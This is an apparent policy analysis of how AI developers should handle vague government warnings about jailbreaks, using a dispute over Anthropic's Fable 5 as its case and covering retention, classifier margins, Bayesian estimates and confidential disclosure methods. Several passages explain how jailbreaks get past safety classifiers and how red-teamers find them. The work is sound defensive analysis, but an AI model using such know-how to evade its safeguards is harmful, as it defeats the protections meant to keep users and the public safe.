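A developer can search only the conversations it has kept. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, it began keeping all of the models' prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. Individual subscribers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode agreements these businesses had negotiated.

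Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the Commerce Department's letter arrived, so 30 days of records covered that whole period. A developer looking for a six-week-old attack on an older model would probably have deleted the evidence already.

Anthropic said at launch that it would use the stored data only for safety and would not train models on it. By default, nobody at the company can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

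Many businesses still objected. Banks, hospitals and law firms have strict rules about who may see information such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. A business that lets another company store its data may also have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that by September, objections from businesses had led the company to back away from the rule.

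Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, but it alerts the customer, whose staff review the findings. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors without any retention until the system was ready. For everyone else, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists a default minimum retention period of 30 days, including for Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

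This largely answers the privacy objection, but it makes a warning that gives no specifics harder to investigate. If a bank keeps its own records and reviews its own alerts, Anthropic's staff would have to ask the bank to search them. If a customer's data isn't retained, there would be nothing to search, and only the classifiers that run during a conversation could catch an attack. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved login details stolen from business customers, so leaving these customers out of an investigation may not be safe.

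### Looking for the flaw and its finder

Engineers should attack the model themselves while the search runs. They can begin with jailbreaks from earlier tests, vary them, and concentrate on whatever field the officials have named.

A developer that searches for the problem will probably find something. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single questions and answers within hours and extended it to long tasks within days. Anthropic's launch announcement describes the results more cautiously, as progress towards a universal jailbreak. On either account, a skilled team that attacks a new model for a day may well succeed, but it won't know whether it has found the flaw that worried officials. The team should fix what it finds, but it shouldn't tell the government that the problem is solved.

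The team also has to find out whether its jailbreak is dangerous by trying it on targets that weaker models cannot handle. Mowshowitz suggests using real software with an unpatched flaw, and testers who do not know where the flaw is.

It may be quicker to ask who sent the report. In Anthropic's case, the likely sources would be CAISI, UK AISI, the private firms that tested the model before release, the Glasswing partners and the cloud companies that sell access to it. The company should ask whether they have found anything recently and promise that nobody will be penalized for saying yes. It should contact foreign testers early. Mowshowitz points out that the June order cut off UK AISI, one of Anthropic's most capable testers, from the models just when Anthropic needed help.

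If a partner produces a report that seems to match, the developer should ask officials to confirm that it is the right one, which they can do with a yes. Without confirmation, the developer may spend days fixing the wrong flaw. Anthropic faced this risk when it believed, but could not be sure, that it had the report behind the order.

From the first call onwards, the developer should write down who called, when, what they asked for, and which questions they answered or declined. It should send officials a summary the same day and ask them to correct it. An agreed note from June 12 would show whether talks began early in the morning or at 1 p.m., and whether officials asked Anthropic for a repair or only for a withdrawal.

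### Temporary measures

The developer can make the model safer before the investigation finishes. The table lists the main options from mild to severe.

| Measure | What the developer needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Nothing, though the field of harm helps | Staff time and some privacy |
| A wider safety margin | The field of harm | More harmless requests blocked |
| A weaker model for risky requests | The field of harm, unless the weaker model takes every request | Worse answers |
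| Limits on features or users | Which features or users the attack depends on | Some customers lose part of the service |
| Full withdrawal | Which model is affected | Everyone loses the model |

Closer monitoring does little to stop a first successful attack. It lets the developer ban an account sooner and may reveal what the attack looks like.

The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks anyway to make its classifiers more cautious. A classifier in effect estimates how risky a request is, and the developer decides how much risk to tolerate before blocking it. If the developer blocked only requests that look clearly dangerous, an attacker would need to disguise a request only slightly. The wider the margin, the safer the attacker has to make a dangerous request look. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than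 for any earlier model.

Suppose people send a million requests about computer security and 1,000 of them are dangerous. At the normal setting, the classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, so it lets 50 dangerous requests through and wrongly blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. With a wider margin, it blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones, so it lets only 10 dangerous requests through but wrongly blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. The wider margin stops 40 more dangerous requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones.

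That may be worthwhile for a few days, but it is a poor way to run a product. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but this is an average over all users, and people who work in security or biology presumably encountered them far more often. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions by the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. Some of that reduction came from Anthropic's policy decision to let the newer model search for software vulnerabilities.

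A developer who doesn't know the jailbreak technique can block it by widening the classifier's margin only if the technique leaves requests looking at least slightly suspicious. If the technique makes the classifier rate a dangerous request as clearly safe, no practical margin will stop it. Amazon's technique got past Fable 5's classifiers even though their margin was already unusually wide.

Sending risky requests to a weaker model has the same limitation, because a classifier still has to recognise them. The developer can avoid this by sending all requests in a field to the weaker model. Anthropic did almost that with biology when it launched Fable 5, and didn't need to know about any particular jailbreak to do so. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

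If officials won't even say which field the vulnerability involves, the developer can send every request to a weaker model. Attackers then lose whatever only the stronger model could do. For customers who pay for the stronger model, this is much like withdrawing it, but they still get answers, which is far less disruptive than getting error messages. This approach fails if the flaw also lets attackers get something dangerous from the weaker model.

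To limit features or users, a developer has to guess how the attack works. A developer worried about hacking might stop the model from carrying out long tasks on its own, since UK AISI's most serious findings about OpenAI's models involved such tasks. It might also restrict new accounts. CNAS suggests allowing access only to users who have verified their identity, but a company without a verification system cannot introduce one within hours.

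Full withdrawal works against any flaw in the model, known or unknown. It does not retrieve information that attackers have already obtained, and it does little good if they can get the same help elsewhere.

Some of these measures are also much faster than others. A developer should be able to change a classifier's setting or redirect requests quickly, but the new classifier that satisfied the government in June took Anthropic more than two weeks.

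### How much should a warning change the estimate?

The sensible measure depends on how likely the warning is to concern a serious flaw, meaning one that gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. Here it requires the probability of a serious flaw before the warning, how often the source warns when there is one, and how often it warns when there isn't.

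Imagine 1,000 releases of powerful models (all numbers here are illustrative). In 50 of them (5%), someone finds a serious flaw during the first week. The government hears about it and warns the developer in 60% of those cases, which makes 30 genuine warnings. The other 950 releases have no serious flaw, and a careful government wrongly issues a warning after 2% of them, which makes 19 false alarms. Developers therefore receive 49 warnings, 30 of them genuine, so a warning raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 61%.

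If a less careful source wrongly warned about 20% of the releases without a serious flaw, it would produce 190 false alarms alongside the same 30 genuine warnings. A warning would then raise the chance of a serious flaw to only 14%.

Another way to write the calculation uses odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if there is a flaw ÷ chance of a warning if there is none)

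The fraction in brackets is 60% ÷ 2%, or 30, for the careful source and 60% ÷ 20%, or 3, for the careless one. The table shows the result for three starting estimates.

| Chance of a serious flaw before the warning | After a warning from a source that wrongly warns 2% of the time | 6% of the time | 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| 5% | 61% | 34% | 14% |
| 20% | 88% | 71% | 43% |

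The starting estimate makes a large difference, and it depends on what counts as serious. UK AISI's record suggests a high estimate for a new model if any universal jailbreak counts, but the estimate should be much lower if only the worst ones do. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic said it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5 or the two models that followed it.

A source's record can also mislead. The careful source issues a warning after only 2% of releases without a serious flaw, but such releases are so common that 39% of its warnings are false. A developer that looks only at past warnings may therefore underrate the source.

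There is hardly any record of whether such warnings prove right. The June order is the only publicly known case of its kind, and the two sides disagree about whether the flaw was serious. One case should not count for much. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a short record. By that rule, a source whose only warning was a false alarm would have a 1 in 3 chance of being right next time, and a source with ten false alarms in a row would have a 1 in 12 chance.

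Further evidence can change the estimate quickly. The careless source's warning raised the chance that the flaw is serious to 14%. If officials add that someone has used the flaw in a real attack, and that answer is five times as likely when the flaw is serious as when it isn't, the chance rises to 44%. The short questions are therefore worth asking even when officials will say nothing about the method.

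Each independent warning multiplies the odds in the same way. If six companies, each as unreliable as the careless source, had found a problem independently, the chance that it was real would rise from 5% to 97%. If five of them were only repeating the sixth, the chance would rise to 14%, the same as after a single warning. It therefore mattered more whether the companies that called Washington in June had done their own tests than how many called.

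A warning without details is hard to interpret. The details may be secret because the flaw is serious, or officials may be passing on something they heard by phone and do not understand. A developer that has dealt with the same officials before will be better able to judge which is more likely.

### Stay online or withdraw?

The second calculation compares the harm that withdrawing the model might prevent with the cost of withdrawing it. Suppose, again for illustration, that if a serious flaw exists, each hour carries a 0.1% chance that someone uses it to cause a $10 billion disaster. Over 24 hours the chance is about 2.4%, so the expected harm is about $240 million if the flaw is certain to exist and proportionally less if it isn't.

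Withdrawal costs $1 million an hour in lost business, plus $20 million in lasting damage to the company's reputation, so withdrawing for a day costs $44 million. As a middle course, the developer could send requests in one field to a weaker model. Suppose this costs $500,000 an hour and halves the risk.

| Expected total cost over 24 hours | 5% chance of a serious flaw | 14% | 34% | 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
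| Change nothing | $12 million | $34 million | $82 million | $146 million |
| Use a weaker model for one field | $18 million | $29 million | $53 million | $85 million |
| Withdraw the model | $44 million | $44 million | $44 million | $44 million |

On these assumptions, the developer should change nothing below a 10% chance, use the weaker model between 10% and about 27%, and withdraw above that. A warning from the careful source would justify a withdrawal, but one from the careless source would justify only using the weaker model.

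The result depends heavily on the assumed harm, which nobody can estimate well. If the disaster would cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, changing nothing is the cheapest choice in every column. Changing nothing is also cheapest if attackers can easily switch to another model, because withdrawing this one then prevents very little harm. If Anthropic was right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, that report alone could not justify taking Fable 5 offline.

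The best choice also depends heavily on the $20 million of lasting damage. If a one-day outage did no lasting harm, withdrawal would cost $24 million and be the best choice at any probability above 10%.

There is little public evidence on the real costs. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch did not change its forecast after the June order. It still expected Anthropic's revenue to be running at about $93 billion a year by May 2027. Much of Anthropic's business depended on models that the order did not affect. The forecast works out to about $10.6 million an hour for the whole company, so the $1 million in the example assumes that the withdrawn model brings in roughly a tenth of Anthropic's revenue.

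FutureSearch found that the order mainly made bad outcomes worse. Its central forecast for Anthropic's market value after a share sale stayed near $1.1 trillion, but its pessimistic forecast fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the controls, the pessimistic figure recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. The damage from more than two weeks offline was evidently bearable, at least for a company growing this fast. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company told investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm" however they ended.

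Neither the company nor the government bears all the losses in the table. The public would suffer most of the harm from an attack, so a developer that counts only its own losses will keep its product online too often. Officials lose little when a company withdraws a product, so they may ask for withdrawal too readily. Withdrawal also harms users, including defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find weaknesses before attackers could, and that the order shortened the time they had left.

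Staying online to ask questions first also adds expected harm, but relatively little in this example. An extra hour online adds $1.4 million of expected harm at a 14% chance of a serious flaw and $6.1 million at 61%, while an unnecessary day offline costs $44 million. An hour on the phone is therefore worthwhile if the answers have a reasonable chance of changing the decision.

### Should a developer pause first?

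In June, officials wanted Fable 5 taken offline before they discussed the finding, but Anthropic wanted the discussion first. People who think a responsible developer should pause first argue that a pause, unlike a disaster, can be undone. They also argue that officials may know something they are not allowed to share, and that a developer is a poor judge of its own product because it loses money whenever it decides a warning is serious.

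Some critics of the order agree that Anthropic should have paused. Mowshowitz thinks Amazon found no jailbreak and the government's concern was baseless, but still says Anthropic should have taken the model down while persuading officials to change their minds. The reason is mostly political, since refusing the White House was likely to make things worse. Mowshowitz also believes the government must be able to have a model like Fable 5 taken offline and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency, provided someone then examines its claims.

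The opposing argument is that if every developer behaves this way, an official can stop any release by saying that a problem exists. Every current model probably has at least some narrow jailbreaks, so the official can always say this truthfully. Anthropic argued on June 12 that applying the government's standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to cross the White House.

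Other companies might also hold back models or lose customers. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model if a similar order could cost it billions. Alex Stamos, who wrote the security professionals' open letter, told The Verge that businesses were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. These were predictions and impressions from the first days of the dispute, and later events only partly support them. OpenAI did limit its next release, but it did so because the government asked it to.

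Always pausing in response to a warning could also make warnings less useful. If every warning leads to a pause and sending one has no downside for officials, they have less reason to check it first, and the developer's rivals have more reason to bring them weak findings. False alarms then become more common. In the example above, raising the false alarm rate from 2% to 20% cut the chance that a warning was genuine from 61% to 14%.

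Pausing first is easiest to defend when the source has a good record, several sources have found the problem independently, someone is already using the flaw, or a single answer could do irreversible harm, as it might in biology. A pause also achieves most when attackers have no good substitute for the model. On that point the government had a reasonable case in June, because the model behind Fable 5 was better at hacking than any other, even if Amazon's examples did not show this.

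It is more reasonable for a developer to keep a model online while asking questions if officials refuse to answer even harmless ones, won't put the request in writing or can't say when the pause would end. The same is true if weaker models can do the same thing, or if a milder measure would remove much of the risk. Anthropic says the 1 p.m. call on June 12 came with no details and no written request, which is a better reason to ask questions than to leave everything unchanged. The company could have sent all cybersecurity requests to its weaker model that afternoon, but there is no published account of it offering to.

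A 24-hour pause would be a compromise. The developer would restrict or withdraw the model immediately, and officials would agree to answer the basic questions before the pause ended. If they did not answer, the developer would restore the service unless the government had issued a formal order. This would work only if officials were worried about a flaw that someone could identify and fix. It would not have satisfied the official who wanted the model kept offline until the government had strengthened its own systems.

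## Can a government convey a problem without revealing how it was found?

A developer that receives a bare warning does not know whether to believe it or what to repair. Most methods of protecting a secret help with only one of these problems. A report with its source removed may give engineers enough information to repair the flaw. A mathematical proof that the flaw exists can remove the doubt, but engineers learn nothing from it about the cause.

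| Method | What the government puts in | What the developer learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tearline report | A secret report, rewritten | What the flaw is and how credible the source seems | Who found it and how |
| Cleared briefing | The full report | Everything, but only through a few employees | The details, from all other staff |
| Outside review | The full evidence, shown to a third party | How serious the flaw is | The flaw and its source |
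| Blind retesting | Secret test cases | How often attacks still succeed | The test cases |
| Hash commitment | A digital fingerprint of the report | Nothing at first; later, that nobody has altered the report | The report, until officials release it |
| Private set intersection | A list, such as suspicious accounts | Which entries are also on its own list | All the other entries |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A working attack | That the attack works | The attack |

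### Tearline reports

US intelligence agencies have a standard way to share the substance of a secret report without revealing its source. They write a tearline, a portion of the report that omits sensitive sources and methods so that people with a lower clearance, or none, can read it. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive from September 2012, sets the rules and is still listed in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

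A tearline must agree with the report it comes from. When agencies have raw information about a domestic threat that identifies a method of attack, they must issue an unclassified tearline with it. They must also label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined", and tell recipients if that judgement changes. A developer could use the label to help estimate how likely the warning is to be right.

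Suppose an agency finds a jailbreak in a foreign group's messages. Its tearline could name the affected model, describe the technique and the code it produced, and leave out the group and the interception. That might be enough for a repair. But a jailbreak can depend on its exact wording, so a paraphrase may not work when engineers try it. If the agency shared the original wording, the group might learn that someone had read its messages. The agency could avoid both problems by using the technique to write new prompts and passing on those that work. Even one such prompt might be enough for a repair, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

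The exceptions are broad. Agencies may leave out counterintelligence information, material that a foreign government supplied under restrictions, and "sensitive compartmented information", which covers much of what the NSA collects. An agency that preferred to say nothing could probably find an exception that fits, but it would have to justify refusing a request, and the requester could appeal to the head of the agency. Agencies normally have seven days to answer a request, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. ODNI wrote this procedure mainly for other agencies, so a developer would probably need one of them to ask on its behalf.

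The Commerce Department is not an intelligence agency, so these rules did not cover the June letter. Officials could still have used the same format and written a paragraph naming the product, the kind of technique and the harm they feared. Anthropic would then have known whether Amazon's report was the right one.

### Briefing cleared staff

Officials can also show the full report to a developer's employees who have security clearances. These employees see details that a tearline would omit and can ask questions, but they may not repeat what they learn to colleagues without clearance.

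A secret briefing makes a vulnerability awkward to repair. A cleared executive could order a model offline but could not tell the engineers why. A cleared engineer could build a new classifier, but the training examples would reveal the technique to anyone who opened them. The company would have to restrict access to those examples, or the engineer would have to write new ones that officials agreed to release. A company that accepts a secret briefing is also less able to dispute the finding in public. Katie Moussouris could criticise the reasoning behind the June order because she had read Amazon's paper without such a restriction.

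Nationality is a further obstacle, because the US government grants clearances almost exclusively to US citizens and many engineers at AI companies are not citizens. Even eligible engineers may wait months for a background check. A company therefore needs several cleared safeguards engineers before a crisis, and they must be able to do the repair themselves.

The June order created a similar problem without any classified briefing. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a foreign engineer could know all about the jailbreak and still be barred from using the model that needed repair.

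### Asking an outsider to vouch

Officials who will not show the developer their evidence may be willing to show it to a reviewer both sides trust. The reviewer tries to reproduce the attack, measures how often it works and checks whether weaker models can do the same thing. The developer then receives a severity rating, perhaps on the CJS scale, and a statement of how confident the reviewer is.

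No one filled quite this role in June. Anthropic chose Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's paper but not the government's evidence. CAISI, which tested the repaired safeguards, belongs to the department that issued the order. The two sides would do better to agree on several reviewers in advance, so that neither could pick a sympathetic one during a dispute.

A reliable reviewer can change the developer's decision. In the earlier example, a warning from a careless source left a 14% chance that the flaw was serious. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of serious flaws and mistakenly confirms 10% of the others. A confirmation would raise the chance to 59%, and a rejection would lower it to about 2%. With the costs assumed in that example, the developer should withdraw the model after a confirmation and change nothing after a rejection. The reviewer has to finish within hours, though, because until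 then the model is either exposed or offline.

An outside review only establishes whether the developer should take the warning seriously. The developer still has nothing to train a classifier on, so if the review confirms the finding, the government should follow up with a tearline or a briefing.

### Blind retesting

In blind retesting, an evaluator keeps some test cases secret and reports only how the developer's safeguards perform on them. It works in four steps:

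1. The evaluator collects many variations of an attack and divides them at random into a shared set and a held-out set.
2. The developer receives the shared set and changes its safeguards.
3. The evaluator runs both sets against the new version, along with a collection of harmless requests.
4. The developer learns what percentage of each got through.

If every held-out attack fails, the true success rate is probably low but may not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a true rate of 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300), so 300 failures in a row give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, which is roughly 10% for 30 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000.

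The attempts must be independent. If an evaluator runs 10 prompts 30 times each, and each prompt either always works or always fails, the evaluator has run only 10 independent tests. If all 10 fail, the evaluator can conclude only that fewer than about 26% of such prompts work. The result applies only to attacks like those in the collection.

A success rate of 1% may still be too high, because an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also needs to monitor for anyone making hundreds of attempts.

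Comparing the two sets shows whether the developer has repaired the weakness or only blocked the examples. Suppose each set contains 300 attacks, 60% of which worked before the fix.

| Shared attacks that still work | Held-out attacks that still work | Harmless requests blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 300 | 45 of 300 | 1% | The fix is too narrow and mostly recognises the examples |
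| 1 of 300 | 2 of 300 | 1% | The fix covers this kind of attack |
| 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 25% | The developer is blocking much of the field |

In the top row, the held-out rate is 15% and the shared rate is 0.3%. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance between two sets divided at random. A gap between 3 and 9 successes could easily be luck, so the evaluator would need more cases before blaming the developer.

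Repeated tests on the same held-out set make its results less reliable. If a developer submits 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true miss rate of 3%, a typical version will miss nine of 300 attacks, but the best will miss only about four by luck. A developer that picks that version will think it has reduced the miss rate to 1.3%. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of rounds or by using new cases for the final test.

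The results can also reveal information that officials wanted to hide. Suppose officials share no examples and won't say which of four fields the flaw concerns. The developer could submit a version with much stricter classifiers for two of the fields and see whether the success rate falls. A second version would then identify the field, so officials who agree to blind retesting might as well name it at the start. The wording of the prompts is much harder to infer, because a single success rate contains very little information.

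The secret prompts can also leak more directly, because they normally run on the developer's own servers. An evaluator would need an exemption from data retention rules like Anthropic's 30-day policy, or a separate copy of the system. Special hardware might also help. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that keep data encrypted except inside servers verified as trustworthy. Anthropic developed the idea to protect customers' data and its own models, but an evaluator could use it to hide test prompts from the company's staff. The safety classifiers would have to run inside the protected servers too. The test would omit any monitoring that relies on staff reading suspicious conversations, so the safeguards might look weaker than they are.

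### Proving later what officials knew

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string. Officials could use this to commit to a report without showing it. They would add a long random number to the report, calculate the hash and send only the hash to the developer. When they later released the report and the random number, the developer could repeat the calculation and check that the strings matched.

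The random number prevents the developer from guessing the answers on the form. The short questions a developer might ask on the first call had only 96 possible combinations of answers. If officials hashed a form containing just those answers, the developer could hash all 96 possible forms and see which one matched.

A match proves that officials had that exact report by the date they sent the hash, but not that the report was true or that they found the flaw themselves. Officials could commit to ten reports and later release only the one that turned out to be right, so the developer should keep count of the hashes it receives. The developer learns nothing from a hash if officials never release the report.

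A commitment would have been useful in June. If Lutnick had included a hash of the specific concern in the letter, officials could later have proved whether it was Amazon's technique, Chinese access to Mythos or something else, and whether the government already had its own test results that day. Adding the hash would have taken a few minutes and revealed nothing to anyone who stole the letter.

### Comparing lists in private

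Private set intersection lets two parties find out which entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one standard version, each party scrambles its entries with a secret number and sends them to the other party, which scrambles them again with its own. If *h*(*x*) is a number calculated from an entry *x*, and the two secret numbers are *a* and *b*, the order of scrambling makes no difference because (*h*(*x*)^*a*)^*b* equals (*h*(*x*)^*b*)^*a*. The parties use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to *a* or *b*. An entry on both lists therefore produces matching scrambled values, and neither party can read the other's remaining entries.

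Suppose an intelligence agency has 200 email addresses belonging to a hacking group. It could compare them with a developer's customer list without handing over the addresses or seeing the names of other customers. If the developer receives the matches, it can search those accounts for the jailbreak. But the developer also learns whom the agency is watching, and the group may become suspicious if the developer bans the accounts. A more cautious version reveals only the number of matches, so the developer would learn only whether the group was using its model.

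Either party can cheat by adding guesses to its list. An agency might add journalists' addresses to find out which journalists were customers, so the developer should insist that the agency's list be short and perhaps that a court or an inspector approve it.

The method is much less useful for comparing prompts, because it finds only exact matches and a jailbreak can still work after someone changes a comma. It works better for whole files, such as the report that Anthropic believed was behind the June order, although officials could have confirmed that report just by saying yes.

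### Zero-knowledge proofs of software flaws

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a software flaw, the statement might be "I know an input that makes this program write outside its allotted memory". Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues built a system that produces such proofs for real programs (*Cheesecloth*, 2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work.

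Both sides start with the same public program. Cheesecloth translates it into instructions for a simple imaginary computer, then into a large set of equations that hold only if every step of a run follows from the one before and a forbidden event happens during the run. The finder privately supplies the input that triggers the flaw. The two sides' computers then exchange messages until the verifier is convinced that the finder's input satisfies all the equations.

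Cuéllar and colleagues tested the system on three flaws that were already public and fixed.

| Program | Flaw | Steps in the run | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter for the Game Boy Advance | Writes outside its memory | About 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | Writes outside its memory | About 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | Heartbleed, which leaks private data | About 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

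The researchers used a computer with 128 processor cores. Heartbleed was the hardest case, partly because they first had to define what counts as a leak. They marked passwords as belonging to one connection and then proved that the program sent a marked password to a different connection. They accepted that their method would miss some leaks, because a proof that a program might leak would not help the verifier.

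The proofs do reveal which version of the program is affected, the general kind of flaw and roughly how many steps it takes to trigger the flaw. For Heartbleed, the verifier also learned the maximum length of the malicious request, but nothing in the proof indicated which function was faulty.

A vendor that received such a proof could no longer dismiss the report as a false alarm. It would still have to find the flaw, and knowing only that OpenSSL leaks passwords somewhere in 340,000 instructions would help little. Cuéllar and colleagues mainly wanted to let someone who finds a flaw warn the public without helping attackers, because a vendor that hears of a flaw privately may ignore it. A government could use a proof in the same way, to show the public or Congress that an order had a real basis.

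### Google's hidden quantum circuits

The best-known attempt to disclose a danger this way came from Google in March 2026. Its researchers had found how a future quantum computer could use far fewer resources to break the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. They talked to the US government, then published a zero-knowledge proof in place of the quantum circuits, the lists of operations such a computer would perform. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other researchers to do the same. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) called Google's proof a reasonable use of the technique for a problem with no good precedent.

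One of the two proofs in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that a circuit needing at most 1,175 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, worked on 9,024 test inputs. Google committed to the circuit by publishing its SHA-256 hash, and the inputs are calculated from that hash so that the researchers could not pick easy ones. By the same arithmetic as in blind retesting, 9,024 successes in a row suggest that the circuit fails on fewer than about one input in 3,000.

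Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Google's checker accepted a proof of a nonexistent circuit with 1,164 qubits and none of the most resource-intensive operations. The cryptography was sound, but the program that tested the circuit and counted its operations had bugs, one of which let an operation run without being counted. Google fixed the program, and the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. A developer that relies on a zero-knowledge proof therefore has to trust, or carefully inspect, the program behind it.

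The secret lasted two months, until *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented a circuit in June with 1,192 qubits and about 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. An open competition described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) later produced a circuit that beat Google's on both measures.

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement behind Google's circuits, had not expected the secret to last the year. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains that Schrottenloher had put together clues from the group's earlier papers. It gives three general reasons to expect such secrecy to fail: announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals and spies can learn from the proof whom to threaten for it. Gidney now thinks the group should simply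 publish.

These objections are weaker if a government shows a proof only to the developer, since a private message does not prompt other people to look for the flaw. Two months would also be long enough to fix many jailbreaks. Replacing the cryptography that Google's circuits threaten will take years, but Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build and test its new classifier in June.

### Could anyone prove a jailbreak this way?

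Nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof of a jailbreak, which would show that a particular model gave a harmful answer without revealing the prompt. Cost used to be a major obstacle, but it has fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run (a token is a word or part of one) of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, but Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and works on a model with 400 billion parameters.

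However, whoever finds a vulnerability usually lacks the model's weights, and nobody can prove a calculation without the numbers that go into it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider publishes a hash of its weights and returns a proof with each answer. To get a proof of a jailbreak this way, officials would have to send the prompt to the company they wanted to hide it from. *NanoZK* (2026) can hide a prompt from an outside auditor, but hiding it from the provider requires other tools, such as encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

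Officials could avoid this if the developer gave government testers the weights. Alternatively, a provider could attach a proof to every answer it sends. A finder could save the proof of a harmful answer and later show, in zero knowledge, that it had such a proof. This would hide the prompt from the public and rival companies, but the developer might still find the prompt in its own logs.

Another difficulty is that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness switched off, tiny rounding differences between computers can change a word and everything after it. Solberg removes the rounding differences by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic. But the converted 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, so a jailbreak that works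 on one might fail on the other. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this problem by proving individual answers from a provider's ordinary service, including answers with random choices.

A single proven answer could still mislead, because someone could try a prompt a million times and present the one success. The verifier should therefore supply the random numbers and ask for many runs, which would show both that the flaw exists and how often the prompt triggers it. At Sable's speed, 100 full-length runs would take about two and a half hours and cost about $6.40.

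The hardest part is proving that an answer is harmful. Cheesecloth can check whether a program wrote outside its memory, because that has an exact definition. Jailbreak researchers generally have a person or another model judge answers using written guidelines. The guidelines in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) exclude vague or very short answers but count harmful code even if it contains errors. A finder could prove that a particular model applied such guidelines and judged an answer harmful. But the finder might have tricked that model, and the proof would not establish that the answer gave an attacker anything new.

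Some cyber jailbreaks may be an exception. If the model's answer is code that attacks a known program, a system like Cheesecloth could check whether the attack works without anyone having to define harm. That check, combined with a proof that the model wrote the code, would be strong evidence of a real capability. It would not settle the June argument between Anthropic and the government, because it would not show whether weaker models could write the same code.

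For now, these proofs are better suited to checking the developer than to protecting a finder. After a blind retest, officials need to know that customers use the same version they tested. UK AISI lacked that assurance with GPT-5.5. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose a test and receive a proof that the developer ran the test on the model it had committed to. Producing the proof took about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test. The developer would also have to include its safety classifiers in the proof, since a jailbreak may get past them even if the model is unchanged.

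## What must a government tell a developer by law?

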